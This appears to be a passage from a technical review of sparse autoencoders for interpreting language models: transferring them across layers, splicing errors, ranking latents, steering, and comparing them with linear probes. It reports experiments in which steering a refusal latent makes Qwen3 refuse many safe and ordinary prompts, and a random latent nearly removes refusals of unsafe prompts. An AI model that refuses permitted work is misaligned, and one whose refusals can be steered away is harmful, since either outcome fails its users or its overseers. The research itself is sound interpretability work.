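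6. Decide how much extra error is acceptable. There is no published cut-off. One reasonable limit is the 5 percentage points that Galichin and colleagues measured when they moved base SAEs from web text to chat text, since researchers routinely accept that much. An SAE trained on layer 16 itself provides a second reference point. Llama Scope has one, although it comes from the base model and has a different width and L0.

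7. Test the latents that matter one at a time. For refusal, run a set of labelled prompts and measure how well each latent separates refusals from answers at layer 19 and at layer 16, with and without rescaling. Train a linear probe at layer 16 on separate prompts for comparison. If the probe succeeds and the latent fails, the information is there but the SAE misses it. If both fail, layer 16 may be the wrong place to look.

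8. Read the texts that activate a successful latent most strongly at layer 16 before reusing its old label. If one latent passes but the FVU is poor, use that latent as a detector and ignore the rest of the decomposition.

Testing several layers on both sides of layer 19 shows whether layer 16 is part of a gradual decline or lies beyond a sudden break like the one in Pythia-410m. The result applies only to this SAE and this model. The last layer needs its own test because Ghilardi and colleagues found that its pattern of reconstruction errors differed from those of all the other layers.

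## What to do when no autoencoder exists for the layer you need

Suppose a researcher finds that Goodfire's layer 19 SAE for Llama 3.1 8B doesn't work at layer 16, where the refusal direction is strongest. Training an SAE from scratch would solve the problem but often takes a billion tokens or more. Several options that need less compute may be good enough.

### Moving to a covered layer

If you need layer 16 and an autoencoder exists for layer 19, the easiest option is to study layer 19 instead. The residual stream carries much of its content forward, so questions about what the model represents, such as whether it recognizes a request as harmful before it replies, often have the same answer at both layers.

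Moving to another layer doesn't work for questions about where or how the model computes something. If the researcher wants to know which layer first represents harmfulness, finding it at layer 19 shows only that it first appears at or before that layer. Moving also affects steering, because a direction added after layer 16 can influence 15 later layers, while one added after layer 19 can influence only 12. A latent at layer 19 may also represent the decision to refuse, whereas the researcher was looking for the recognition of harm that led to it.

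Attention may have copied the information to another token between layers 16 and 19, so it makes sense to search every token of the chat template at layer 19. A useful test is to remove the layer 16 direction during the forward pass and check whether the layer 19 latents of interest turn off. If they do, they depend on that direction, but if they keep firing, they probably reflect something else.

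Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer, so the usual reason to move to a different layer would be to get a width of 64k or a medium L0.

### Translating the weights with an affine map

The next option is to map layer 16's activations into layer 19's activation space, run that layer's SAE, and map the result back. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this between two models of different sizes in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. Nobody seems to have tested it between layers of one model, but the algebra is the same.

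Let x be an activation at the uncovered layer and y the activation at the covered layer for the same token. Two affine maps, each a matrix plus a constant vector, predict one from the other:

y ≈ Px + p and x ≈ Qy + q.

Chen and colleagues fit both maps together by minimizing squared error, with a penalty that pushes each map to undo the other. The maps then fold into the SAE's weights:

W_enc′ = W_enc P, b_enc′ = W_enc p + b_enc

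W_dec′ = Q W_dec, b_dec′ = Q b_dec + q.

The result is an ordinary SAE for the uncovered layer. JumpReLU thresholds stay the same because the encoder still computes its values on the covered layer's scale. In the simplest case, P and Q are multiples of the identity matrix, and the method corrects only the mean and size of the activations. Full matrices can also correct for directions that have rotated between the layers.

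SAEs translated from one model to another were usable but clearly worse. When Chen and colleagues moved an SAE from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B without further training, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose from 0.21 to 0.42. They attribute part of the increase to the smaller model's narrower stream, because the translated SAE can only read and write within a space of that size. Two layers of the same model have streams of equal size, so moving an SAE between them wouldn't cause this problem.

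Mapping activations from one layer to another might be inaccurate because an affine map can't reproduce the nonlinear computation between them. *ReSAE* reports that affine maps explain a large share of the variance in later layers of Gemma 2 9B, but that the share falls as the layers get further apart. Massive activations could inflate this share, because a map can explain much of the variance by predicting only those.

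Fitting the maps takes little compute. The *ReSAE* experiments used 500,000 tokens for each set, which a single GPU can process in minutes. Before using the translated SAE, it makes sense to send activations through both maps without the SAE, splice in the result, and measure delta loss. In Gemma 2 9B, this round trip through the smaller model raised the loss from 2.36 to 2.66, and placing an SAE between the maps would normally raise it further.

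Training can also start from a translated SAE. When Chen and colleagues moved SAEs from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m, training from the translated weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than training from random weights, even counting the compute used to fit the maps. For narrow SAEs, fitting the maps took more compute than it saved.

### Fine-tuning a neighbour's SAE

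There is direct evidence that fine-tuning works between neighbouring layers. In the same Pythia-160M experiments that tested unchanged SAEs on every layer, Ghilardi and colleagues also continued training each layer's SAE on the activations of the layer before or after. They lowered the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ and measured the results after every 100 million tokens, compared with the billion tokens used to train the SAEs from scratch.

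They scored each fine-tuned SAE by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

score = (fine-tuned − unchanged) ÷ (from scratch − unchanged).

Each term is the share of next-token loss that the SAE recovers. A score of 0 means fine-tuning didn't help, and 1 means the SAE matched one trained from scratch. The table shows the scores after 100 million tokens.

| Target layer | Starting from the earlier layer's SAE | Starting from the later layer's SAE |
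|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 11 | 1.00 | – |

The two low scores are little cause for concern, because the SAEs for layers 5 and 6 already worked almost equally well on each other's layer, which left little to improve. In the other cases, training on a tenth of the data closed at least 80% of the gap, though most of the SAEs still performed slightly worse than one trained from scratch. Training on another 400 million tokens raised the average score only from 0.89 to about 0.92, so there is little reason to train for much longer.

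Starting from the later layer's SAE gave better reconstruction and loss recovered on average, but the average scores in the table are nearly identical for the two directions. The later SAE's advantage may therefore come mostly from a better starting point, since an unchanged SAE works better on the layer before its own than on the layer after. The averages also cover slightly different layers, because layer 0 has no earlier neighbour and layer 11 has no later one. The later neighbour is still the better choice when both are available.

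Ghilardi and colleagues advise caution with the last layer. When they started training from its SAE, the decoder directions were much less similar to those of an SAE trained from scratch. Reconstruction didn't suffer in the same way (see the scores for layers 10 and 11), so a good delta loss doesn't show that the SAE has found the same latents.

Fine-tuning may also preserve too much of the original SAE. Many latents kept both their index and their meaning, especially the most interpretable ones. This makes it easier to reuse labels, but it may stop the SAE from learning features specific to the new layer. The effect was weaker at most layers when training started from the later SAE. Human raters found no significant difference in interpretability between fine-tuned SAEs and those trained from scratch, but they saw only 32 latents per SAE.

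Training an SAE for layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 million tokens would take a few hours on one A100 GPU. Running the tokens through the first 17 layers takes roughly 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, and training an SAE the size of Goodfire's on the resulting activations takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ more. This may take more tokens than it did for Pythia-160M, because the SAE is wider, the model is larger, and layer 19 is three layers from layer 16 instead of one. The loss on held-out conversations will show when to stop training.

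Llama Scope also has an SAE for layer 16 of the base model. It is probably the better starting point, because adapting a base SAE to a chat model took only 5 million tokens for Mistral-7B. A base SAE from the layer you need generally seems safer than a chat SAE from another layer, unless the base and chat models differ as much as Gemma v1 2B's do.

### One SAE for a group of similar layers

A researcher who needs SAEs for many layers can train one for each group of similar layers. *Group-SAE*, also by Ghilardi and colleagues, groups layers by the angular distance between them. It starts with every layer in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the largest distance between any layer in one and any layer in the other, so a single badly matched pair makes two groups count as far apart.

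To decide when to stop, the researchers find the largest distance D_g within each group g and average it over the G groups:

AMAD = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_G) ÷ G.

The number of groups is the smallest that keeps the average maximum angular distance (AMAD) below 0.2, because quality fell faster above that value. Pythia-160M needs six groups: layers 0 and 1, layer 2 alone, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8, and 9 and 10. Its AMAD is 0.179 with six groups and would be 0.231 with five. The last layer isn't in any group and gets its own SAE.

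Each training example is an activation from a randomly chosen layer in the group. Each SAE still trains on a billion activations in total, so an SAE for two layers gets about half a billion from each. The loss is the FVU instead of the plain squared error, which keeps the layers with the largest activations from dominating.

| Model | Groups | Compute saved | FVU, grouped SAEs | FVU, smaller SAEs for every layer |
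|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 for 11 layers | 42.5% | 0.108 | 0.115 |
| Pythia-410M | 9 for 23 layers | 53.3% | 0.138 | 0.146 |
| Pythia-1B | 6 for 15 layers | 53.7% | 0.182 | 0.188 |

Compared with training a full-size SAE for every layer, grouping layers saves less compute than the drop in the number of SAEs would suggest, because the trainers still have to run the language model once to collect the activations. Grouping raised the FVU by about 0.015 and increased the damage from splicing, measured as a percentage of the model's original loss, by about 0.62 percentage points. Automated interpretability scores barely changed.

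The last column of the table is the fairer comparison because those SAEs took as much compute to train as the grouped ones. Grouping does better on every model, and its advantage is larger on next-token loss, where it reduces the damage from splicing by 16% to 21%. Choosing the groups carefully seems to matter less. Evenly spaced groups had a slightly higher FVU than groups chosen by distance, but on Pythia-160M they did less damage to the loss (5.4% against 6.0%).

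Grouping doesn't help someone who needs only one layer, because a grouped SAE takes as much compute to train as an ordinary one and reconstructs that layer slightly less well. For a whole model, grouping also reduces the number of latents to label, and labeling can cost thousands of dollars even with automated methods. All of the tests used base models with at most a billion parameters, so the 0.2 threshold needs checking before anyone relies on it for a large chat model.

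### Models built to span layers

Lawson and colleagues extended sharing to the whole model by training a single multi-layer SAE on the activations from every layer. Each layer's activation counts as a separate example, so a billion tokens of text supply six billion examples for Pythia-70m and 24 billion for Pythia-410m. Training minimizes the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), averaged over layers.

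With 32 active latents, the average FVU was between 0.08 and 0.11 in four Pythia models, and delta loss was between 0.40 and 0.57. Lawson and colleagues describe these results as comparable to those of single-layer SAEs. But the shared dictionary did worse on next-token loss in Pythia-70m, with a delta loss of 0.57 compared with an average of 0.37 for separate SAEs on the first five of its six layers. Individual latents tended to fire at only one layer for a given token, so sharing a dictionary didn't make it easy to follow a feature through the model.

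A later comparison suggests that sharing an encoder across all layers makes reconstructions less faithful. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, spliced several kinds of SAE into eight models, one layer at a time, and measured the KL divergence in the models' predictions. It averaged about 0.10 for SAEs with one shared encoder and a separate decoder for each layer, 0.08 for separate TopK SAEs and 0.06 for crosscoders. The shared encoder did worst on every model. Lawson's design differs in that it shares the decoder too, but the result is still a reason to prefer small groups of layers.

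Crosscoders, which researchers also use to compare base and chat models, can share one set of latents across several layers of a model. Lawson and colleagues rejected this design because it can't show how a latent's activation changes from layer to layer.

Gemma Scope 2 includes what McDougall and colleagues call weakly causal crosscoders. Each latent j reads from a single layer, r(j), and can write to that layer and any later one that the crosscoder covers:

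fⱼ = σ(wⱼ · x_r(j) + bⱼ)

x̂ₘ = sum of fⱼ dⱼ,ₘ over all latents with r(j) ≤ m, plus a constant vector for layer m.

Here wⱼ is the latent's encoder row, and dⱼ,ₘ is its decoder direction at layer m. A latent that reads from layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B can have a different decoder direction for each of layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, so it can represent a concept whose direction rotates with depth. A latent can write only to the layer it reads from and later ones, so unlike a latent in an ordinary crosscoder, it cannot use information from a later layer to reconstruct an earlier one.

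The crosscoders cover only the four depths where the suite has the widest choice of ordinary SAEs. They come in widths from 64k to 1m, with L0 targets of 50 and 150, for both base and chat models. They cover so few layers because a crosscoder needs decoder directions for every pair of reading and writing layers, which makes the number of parameters grow with the square of the number of layers.

To save training time, McDougall and colleagues initialized each crosscoder's weights from their single-layer SAEs. Joining the SAEs directly produced many duplicates, because several layers had latents for much the same concept. To avoid this, they chose latents from the earliest layer to the latest, and each time they chose one, they ruled out the later-layer latents whose encoder rows best matched its decoder direction. The decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values during training,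 which suggests that the single-layer latents were already good approximations.

A crosscoder can help determine whether the concept that a latent detects at layer 16 is still present at layer 40, but it can't replace a missing SAE. Someone who needs layer 20 of Gemma 3 27B is better off with that layer's own SAE.

Kaneko and colleagues propose another way to follow concepts through a model. They train each layer's active latents to predict those of the next layer, working backward from the output. Training took 12.3 hours for Gemma 2 2B on one GPU, compared with 8.2 hours for ordinary SAEs. In GPT-2 Large, they paired latents with their strongest successors in the next layer and had a language model judge a small sample of 50 pairs per method. It judged that 72% of the pairs had the same meaning, compared with 48% for SAEs trained end to end.

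### Splicing at several layers at once

Splicing in reconstructions at several layers causes their errors to accumulate. Suppose the experiment uses SAEs at layers 2 and 6. The reconstruction at layer 2 omits part of the original activation, so layers 3 to 6 compute their outputs from an inaccurate residual stream. The SAE at layer 6 then receives an activation unlike those it was trained on, and adds its own reconstruction error to the error from layer 2.

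Errors accumulate when SAEs are spliced into several layers at once, but they don't simply add up. In *ReSAE*, splicing ordinary SAEs with few active latents into four layers of Pythia-1.4B did far less damage than the sum of the damage from splicing at each layer alone. This may be because the SAEs tend to drop the same information, which a later SAE can't remove again. Single-layer scores are therefore a poor guide to how several SAEs will perform together.

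The proposed solution is to train each later SAE only on what the earlier layer doesn't already predict. The trainers fit an affine map from the earlier activation x to the later activation y, then train the SAE on the remainder:

r = y − (Ax + c).

To reconstruct the later activation, they add the SAE's output r̂ to a prediction from the earlier reconstruction:

ŷ = Ax̂ + c + r̂.

During splicing, the input to the later SAE is the current activation minus (Ax̂ + c). If the earlier splice has shifted the stream in a way the map can predict, the subtraction cancels that shift and the SAE receives an input close to its training data. The earlier error is still present in ŷ.

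The Gemma 2 9B experiments used SAEs with 65,536 latents, 160 of them active on an average token, trained on 500 million tokens. They tested three spacings between layers 2 and 26:

| Layer gap | Layers with an SAE |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 26 |
| 6 | 2, 8, 14, 20, 26 |
| 8 | 2, 10, 18, 26 |

With all the new SAEs spliced into one forward pass, delta loss ranged from 0.74 to 1.09 across the three gaps, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. Even 0.74 is a large rise in loss.

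When each SAE instead received the clean activation from an unmodified forward pass, delta loss was only 0.03 to 0.06. In that test, each replacement overwrites the effects of the ones before it, so the score depends mainly on the reconstruction at layer 26. Most of the increase in loss in the realistic test therefore seems to come from errors passing from one SAE to the next.

The comparison also favours ReSAE in one respect, because its reconstruction of layer 26 builds on the reconstructions of all the earlier layers. With a gap of 4, it can draw on about 1,120 active latents, while an ordinary SAE has 160 for the same activation. The two methods use the same number of latents across all seven layers, but ReSAE needs many more to describe layer 26 alone.

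Results on Pythia-1.4B were more mixed. When every SAE was spliced in at once, the new SAEs beat ordinary ones only with 160 or 320 active latents, and did worse at the lowest sparsity settings. The method also requires training new SAEs, so it can't fix a suite you have already downloaded.

Many experiments, such as reading latents at several layers, don't require splicing SAE reconstructions into the model. To turn off a latent at each of three layers, a researcher can subtract the latent's activation times its decoder direction from the model's activation at that layer. This preserves the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

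## Finding what drives a reply, and testing it

Once an SAE fits the model and layer, a researcher can use it to look for the latents behind a particular reply. Finding candidates is fairly easy. It is harder to show that a candidate affects the reply, and harder still to show that it does more than a linear probe or a well-written prompt could. When researchers already know which concept they are looking for, SAEs have mostly done worse than probes and prompts.

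### Decomposing one conversation

In the earlier example, Gemma 3 27B refused to explain how to kill a Python process. The following steps find an explanation for the refusal and test it.

1. Apply the chat template to the question and let the model write its reply. Label each token as template, user or reply.
2. Run the finished conversation through the model in one forward pass and record the residual stream at the SAE's layer. Attention only looks backward, so these activations match the ones from generation, apart from rounding.
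3. Encode each vector with the SAE. With an L0 of 60, a 300-token conversation gives about 18,000 latent activations, far too many to read.
4. Choose the token positions that bear on the question.
5. Collect one set of prompts that the model refuses and a similar set that it answers. Rank the latents by how differently they behave on the two sets.
6. For the top 20 or so, read the texts that activate them most strongly, along with any automatic labels.
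7. Intervene on the remaining candidates one at a time, using prompts that played no part in the ranking, and see whether the reply changes.

Step 5 is sometimes unnecessary. *Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen3 model that mixed Chinese text into its answer to an English prompt. The Qwen team ranked latents by how strongly they fired on that answer and found a highly active one for Chinese text. Suppressing it during generation removed the Chinese and kept the English answer. In a second example, activating a latent for classical Chinese shifted the style of a modern Chinese story to classical.

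Ranking by strength worked in the first case because Chinese stands out in an English reply. But the latent explains little, because the Chinese was already visible in the reply and the latent doesn't show what triggered it. These are single examples, so we can't judge from them how often the method works.

### Which tokens to read

The best place to start looking for why a model refused is the tokens before its reply. Once the model has written "I'm sorry", latents on later tokens may fire only because a refusal is under way.

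Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B using latents from several token positions. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole sequence generally worked best, but using only its value at the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well. They suspect that the model gathers information about the prompt's harmfulness at that marker.

The maximum suits information that could appear anywhere, such as one dangerous detail in a long prompt. Longer prompts give latents more chances to fire, which can raise the maximum, so the prompts in the two sets should have similar lengths.

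Some properties belong to a whole turn rather than a single token. A June 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two SAEs for the same layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, one trained on activations averaged over each turn of a conversation and the other an ordinary per-token SAE. On one prompt, the per-token SAE's top latents were about arithmetic and digits. The turn-averaged SAE's top latent was about incorrect answers in number puzzles, which is much closer to what a person would want to know.

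### Ranking latents by contrast

There are two common scores for latent j. One is the difference in its mean activation between refused and answered prompts. The other is the difference in how often it fires:

Δⱼ = P(latent j fires | refused) − P(latent j fires | answered).

The first list favours latents with large activations, while the second counts a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one. Both take seconds to compute, so it makes sense to look at both.

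Chance alone can produce a large Δ. With 200 prompts in each set, Δ has a standard error of 0.05 for a latent that fires on half of all prompts. Among 10,000 such latents, the largest Δ would be about 0.2 by chance.

Contrast also picks up any accidental difference between the sets. Smith and colleagues compared harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another and found that one of the best latents for separating them fired on question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The discovery helped them clean their data, but they could have mistaken the latent for one that represents harmlessness.

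Even without such accidents, the latents at the top of the list may not be the best ones to intervene on. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, looked for latents that help Gemma 2 9B with mathematics. They collected problems that the model solved in English but failed in Thai, Korean or Vietnamese, and kept latents that were the strongest on at least one token of the English solutions but on no token of the failed ones. Because the two sets of solutions differ in language as well as correctness, the list will include latents for English. They discarded the more frequent half of the list and steered with latents from the 50th to the 90th percentile.

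| Accuracy on 311 problems (%) | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| Latents from the middle of the ranking | 49.2 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Latents from the top of the ranking | 46.0 | 45.7 | 47.9 |
| Random latents | 47.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 |

The top latents made the model worse in all three languages. In Vietnamese, random latents helped slightly more than the selected ones, and the gain in Thai was three problems. Turning latents off gives better evidence. Turning off the selected latents lowered English accuracy from 56.9% to 50.2–54.0%, depending on the target language, while turning off random latents lowered it only to 55.1–55.5%.

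*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds, across several tasks and steering methods, that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice. Latents whose directions are similar to a linear probe's tend to steer about equally well. The SAE may have split one concept across some of these latents, so searching by similarity to a probe could find pieces of the concept that the contrast misses.

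### What automatic labels are worth

Most published labels come from automated interpretability. Smith and colleagues gave the labelling model the texts that activated a latent most strongly, along with texts that activated it more weakly and texts that did not activate it. To score each label, they had the model use it to predict the latent's activations on new texts, then computed the rank correlation between the predicted and true activations.

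An SAE's average score can mislead someone who reads whole conversations. The average will be high if most latents detect rare word pairs, even if a few uninterpretable latents fire on nearly every token and account for most of the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it fires, which better reflects the latents a reader will see.

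A label describes when a latent fires, so it may not describe how the latent affects the output. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) also note in *AxBench* that labels on Neuronpedia often skew toward individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

A quick way to check a latent's label is to write a dozen short texts that would distinguish it from the closest alternative labels. For a latent labelled "refusal", these might include an apology in a customer-service email, a polite "no" to a dinner invitation, and a harmful request that the model answers. If the latent fires on the email, it may represent apologies.

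Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead take labels from the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They ran posts from 11 forums through Gemma 2 9B, measured the share of each post's tokens on which a latent fired, and then matched latents to the tags. This works only for concepts that someone has already tagged, but it tests every label against many examples where it should not apply.

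### Turning a latent up or down

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αdⱼ.

A researcher can also clamp the latent, which sets its activation to a chosen value c. The software decodes the edited list of latents and adds back the original reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. Because the decoder is linear, everything except latent j cancels:

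x′ = x + (c − fⱼ(x))dⱼ.

Setting c = 0 removes the latent's contribution. Some code leaves out the error term, so the measured effect combines the latent's own effect with the damage from splicing in the SAE's reconstruction.

If a latent drives refusal, adding its direction should make the model refuse harmless prompts, and removing it should prevent refusals that would otherwise occur. The first result alone shows that the direction can cause refusals, but not that the model relies on it.

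### The refusal latent in Qwen3

He and colleagues tried the first of these tests on their Qwen3-Instruct SAEs. They kept the latents that fired on at least five tokens of their scripted hacking refusal, then chose the most effective one for steering in each model. This was latent 6848 at layer 19 of Qwen3-4B and latent 10661 at layer 18 of Qwen3-1.7B. They added the chosen latent's direction at every token except the first.

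The table shows the share of prompts refused. XSTest checks whether models refuse too much, using 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The ordinary instructions come from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from four published collections.

| Model | Prompts | No steering | Random latent | Refusal latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | XSTest, unsafe | 0.685 | 0.023 | 0.950 |
| Qwen3-4B | XSTest, safe | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.516 |
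| Qwen3-4B | Harmful instructions | 0.760 | 0.012 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary instructions | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful instructions | 0.417 | 0.003 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Ordinary instructions | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.106 |

He and colleagues wanted a latent that makes the model refuse any request. On XSTest, the steered 4B model refuses 53 more unsafe prompts and 121 more safe ones. The refusals of safe prompts are evidence that the latent drives refusal itself and doesn't just help the model recognize harm. The steered model also refuses more than a quarter of ordinary instructions, so this steering would be a very poor safety measure.

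The smaller model pays less. On XSTest it refuses 33 more unsafe prompts and only 13 more safe ones.

The most surprising result is that the random latent nearly eliminates refusals of unsafe prompts. He et al. conclude that it disrupts the model's behaviour indiscriminately. That is probably right, but their scoring can't confirm it. They count a reply as a refusal only if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't" anywhere, so gibberish and real help with a crime both count as answers. The unchanged refusal score on safe XSTest prompts doesn't show that the model still works, because gibberish would score near zero there too.

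If a random steering vector of this size breaks the model, the refusal latent may be breaking it too. A steered model that only repeats "I'm sorry" would count as refusing every prompt. As He and colleagues increased the steering strength α, refusals of unsafe prompts peaked at an α of about 0.3 to 0.5 and then fell to near zero. This also suggests that the useful range is close to the strength at which the model breaks. He and colleagues chose that range using results on the same three datasets, so the reported scores are probably a little optimistic.

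It is unclear what α is a multiple of, which matters to anyone repeating the experiment. If the decoder direction has length one, adding half of it should hardly affect a model this size, so the code may scale it by a factor missing from the printed formula.

The target latent clearly has an effect that the random one doesn't. A better experiment would have a person or a second model judge whether each reply is coherent, and would compare the target latent with many random ones at strengths that cause similar damage. It would also test the refusal direction that He and colleagues had already computed to choose the layer. If that direction causes as many refusals with less damage, the SAE has provided a label but hasn't improved steering.

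### What else the Qwen team does with latents

*Qwen-Scope* uses contrastive ranking to build a toxicity classifier. For each of 13 languages, the Qwen team ran 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts through a base model, ranked latents by Δ, and kept between one and ten latents from a layer. The classifier needs no further training and labels a text toxic if any of these latents fires on any token.

On 1,000 held-out English texts, half of them toxic, the best layer reached an F1 above 0.90 in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.67 for labelling every text toxic. Choosing the best layer on the test texts inflates the result slightly, but the layer with the largest Δ in the discovery data was usually the best one or close to it. Averaged over the languages, a tenth of the discovery data gave 99% of the performance reached with all of it. Latents found in English worked well on Russian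 and French, and much less well on Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

An F1 of 0.90 on balanced data can still mean many false alarms in use. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If 1% of real messages are toxic, only about 8% of the flagged messages will be toxic. The Qwen team didn't train a linear probe on the same texts, so it is unclear how much less accurate the simple rule is than a probe. With the rule, though, a moderator can see which latent fired and on which word.

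The other applications use latents to choose or create data. To compare two benchmarks, the team lists the latents that each one activates at the last token of its problems. About 63% of the latents listed for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, are also listed for the harder MATH. To extend a safety dataset, they look for safety-related latents that no existing example activates, then generate examples that activate them. In fine-tuning, they penalize language-specific latents to reduce unwanted switching between languages. In reinforcement learning, they steer with latents for repetition to produce bad examples that the model learns to avoid. A bad label matters less in these uses because developers can judge the trained model by its behavior.

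### Probes are better at detecting known concepts

The toxicity result lacks a comparison with a linear probe. In Smith and colleagues' 2025 test on harmful requests, a linear probe beat classifiers built on SAE latents, and that comparison did the most to lower expectations for SAEs.

The training set contained 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks and some with harmless tasks applied to alarming text, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution test had 3,850 prompts with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks. The latent-based classifiers were the ones whose performance fell on the new prompts. The researchers had designed the test with SAEs in mind, because they expected that a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

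Unsuitable training text was a likely cause, because the original chat SAEs in Gemma Scope weren't trained on the model's replies. Besides training from scratch, the team tried fine-tuning from both the base and the chat versions, resetting some of the latents, and adding the harmful prompts to the training text. None of the variations matched the probe. Training an SAE on the harmful prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn a clean latent for what they have in common.

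Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment tests whether a classifier should depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations well, so even a perfect SAE might not give classifiers that generalize better. Another commenter pointed out that a probe with clean labelled data is close to the ideal tool for this task, and that the model's own concept may differ slightly from the one the labels define. One of the report's co-authors answered that a slightly worse result would have been fine, but that a large gap suggests the SAE hasn't found the right concepts.

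The practical conclusion doesn't depend on this dispute: with a few hundred labelled examples, a probe is the first thing to try.

Probes have trouble with new kinds of data too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether Gemma 2 represents that a question can be answered from the information given. They chose latents and trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. On more SQuAD questions, the best single latents were about 80% accurate and the probes about 90%. On other datasets, both were erratic. Some latents matched the probe on similar passages and outperformed it on questions about celebrities, but the latents did badly on yes/no questions.

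The same SAEs contained good latents for the other datasets, but a search on SQuAD didn't find them. Combining several latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Manifund's *understanding sae features using sparse feature circuits*, the project page for this work, adds that no latent reliably beat the probe on all the unfamiliar datasets. For refusals, this means choosing latents using several kinds of request and testing them on a kind left out of the search.

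*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reaches a similar conclusion from a broader comparison. SAE classifiers sometimes outperformed ordinary classifiers on individual datasets, but adding them to a pool of ordinary classifiers gave no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that promising SAE results misled them several times, and that these results disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

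### Prompts are better at steering

*AxBench* compares ways of making Gemma 2 chat models include a given concept in their answers. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each layer from Neuronpedia's labels, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

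The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B and later results from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
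| SAE, Arad and colleagues, selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels for the poor SAE scores. When they used labelled examples to pick a better latent for each concept, the average AUROC for detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. A latent that detects a concept well may be a poor way to produce it. Similarly, linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs.

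### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

Arad and colleagues built their selection method on this difference between detecting and producing. They first multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, which gives the 20 tokens that the latent should promote most. They then turn the latent up strongly on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at the most favoured of those tokens. With r as its rank, p as its probability and V as the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they compute

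P = (1 − r/V) p.

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. It takes about one forward pass per latent and needs no labelled examples.

One latent at layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary" but has an output score of almost zero. Turning it up makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, at layer 22, has an output score of 0.81, and turning it up moderately makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Most latents with high output scores were in the last third of the model.

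Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 brings SAE scores close to LoRA's at layer 20, but the comparison favors the SAEs. Even without selection, Arad and colleagues' scores are well above those of Wu and colleagues, so some of the improvement comes from other differences in the setup. Selection multiplies the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. It also drops the concepts whose latents fail the test, while the LoRA and prompting scores cover all the concepts.

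The output score also favours concepts with characteristic words. "Hair" and apologetic refusals have such words, but a tendency to flatter the user may not. Latents in the middle layers scored low, but He and colleagues found their best refusal direction in the middle of Qwen3-4B, so a low score in those layers is a weak reason to discard a latent.

Jørgensen and Hansen combined a loose version of this filter with their Stack Exchange labels. On several forums, SAE steering roughly matched the LoRA score from *AxBench* but did worse than prompting. The filter contributed modestly, so most of the gain probably came from better labels. They kept at most the 50 best matches between latents and tags in each forum, so the results show how well the best latents steer but not how many concepts have a usable latent.

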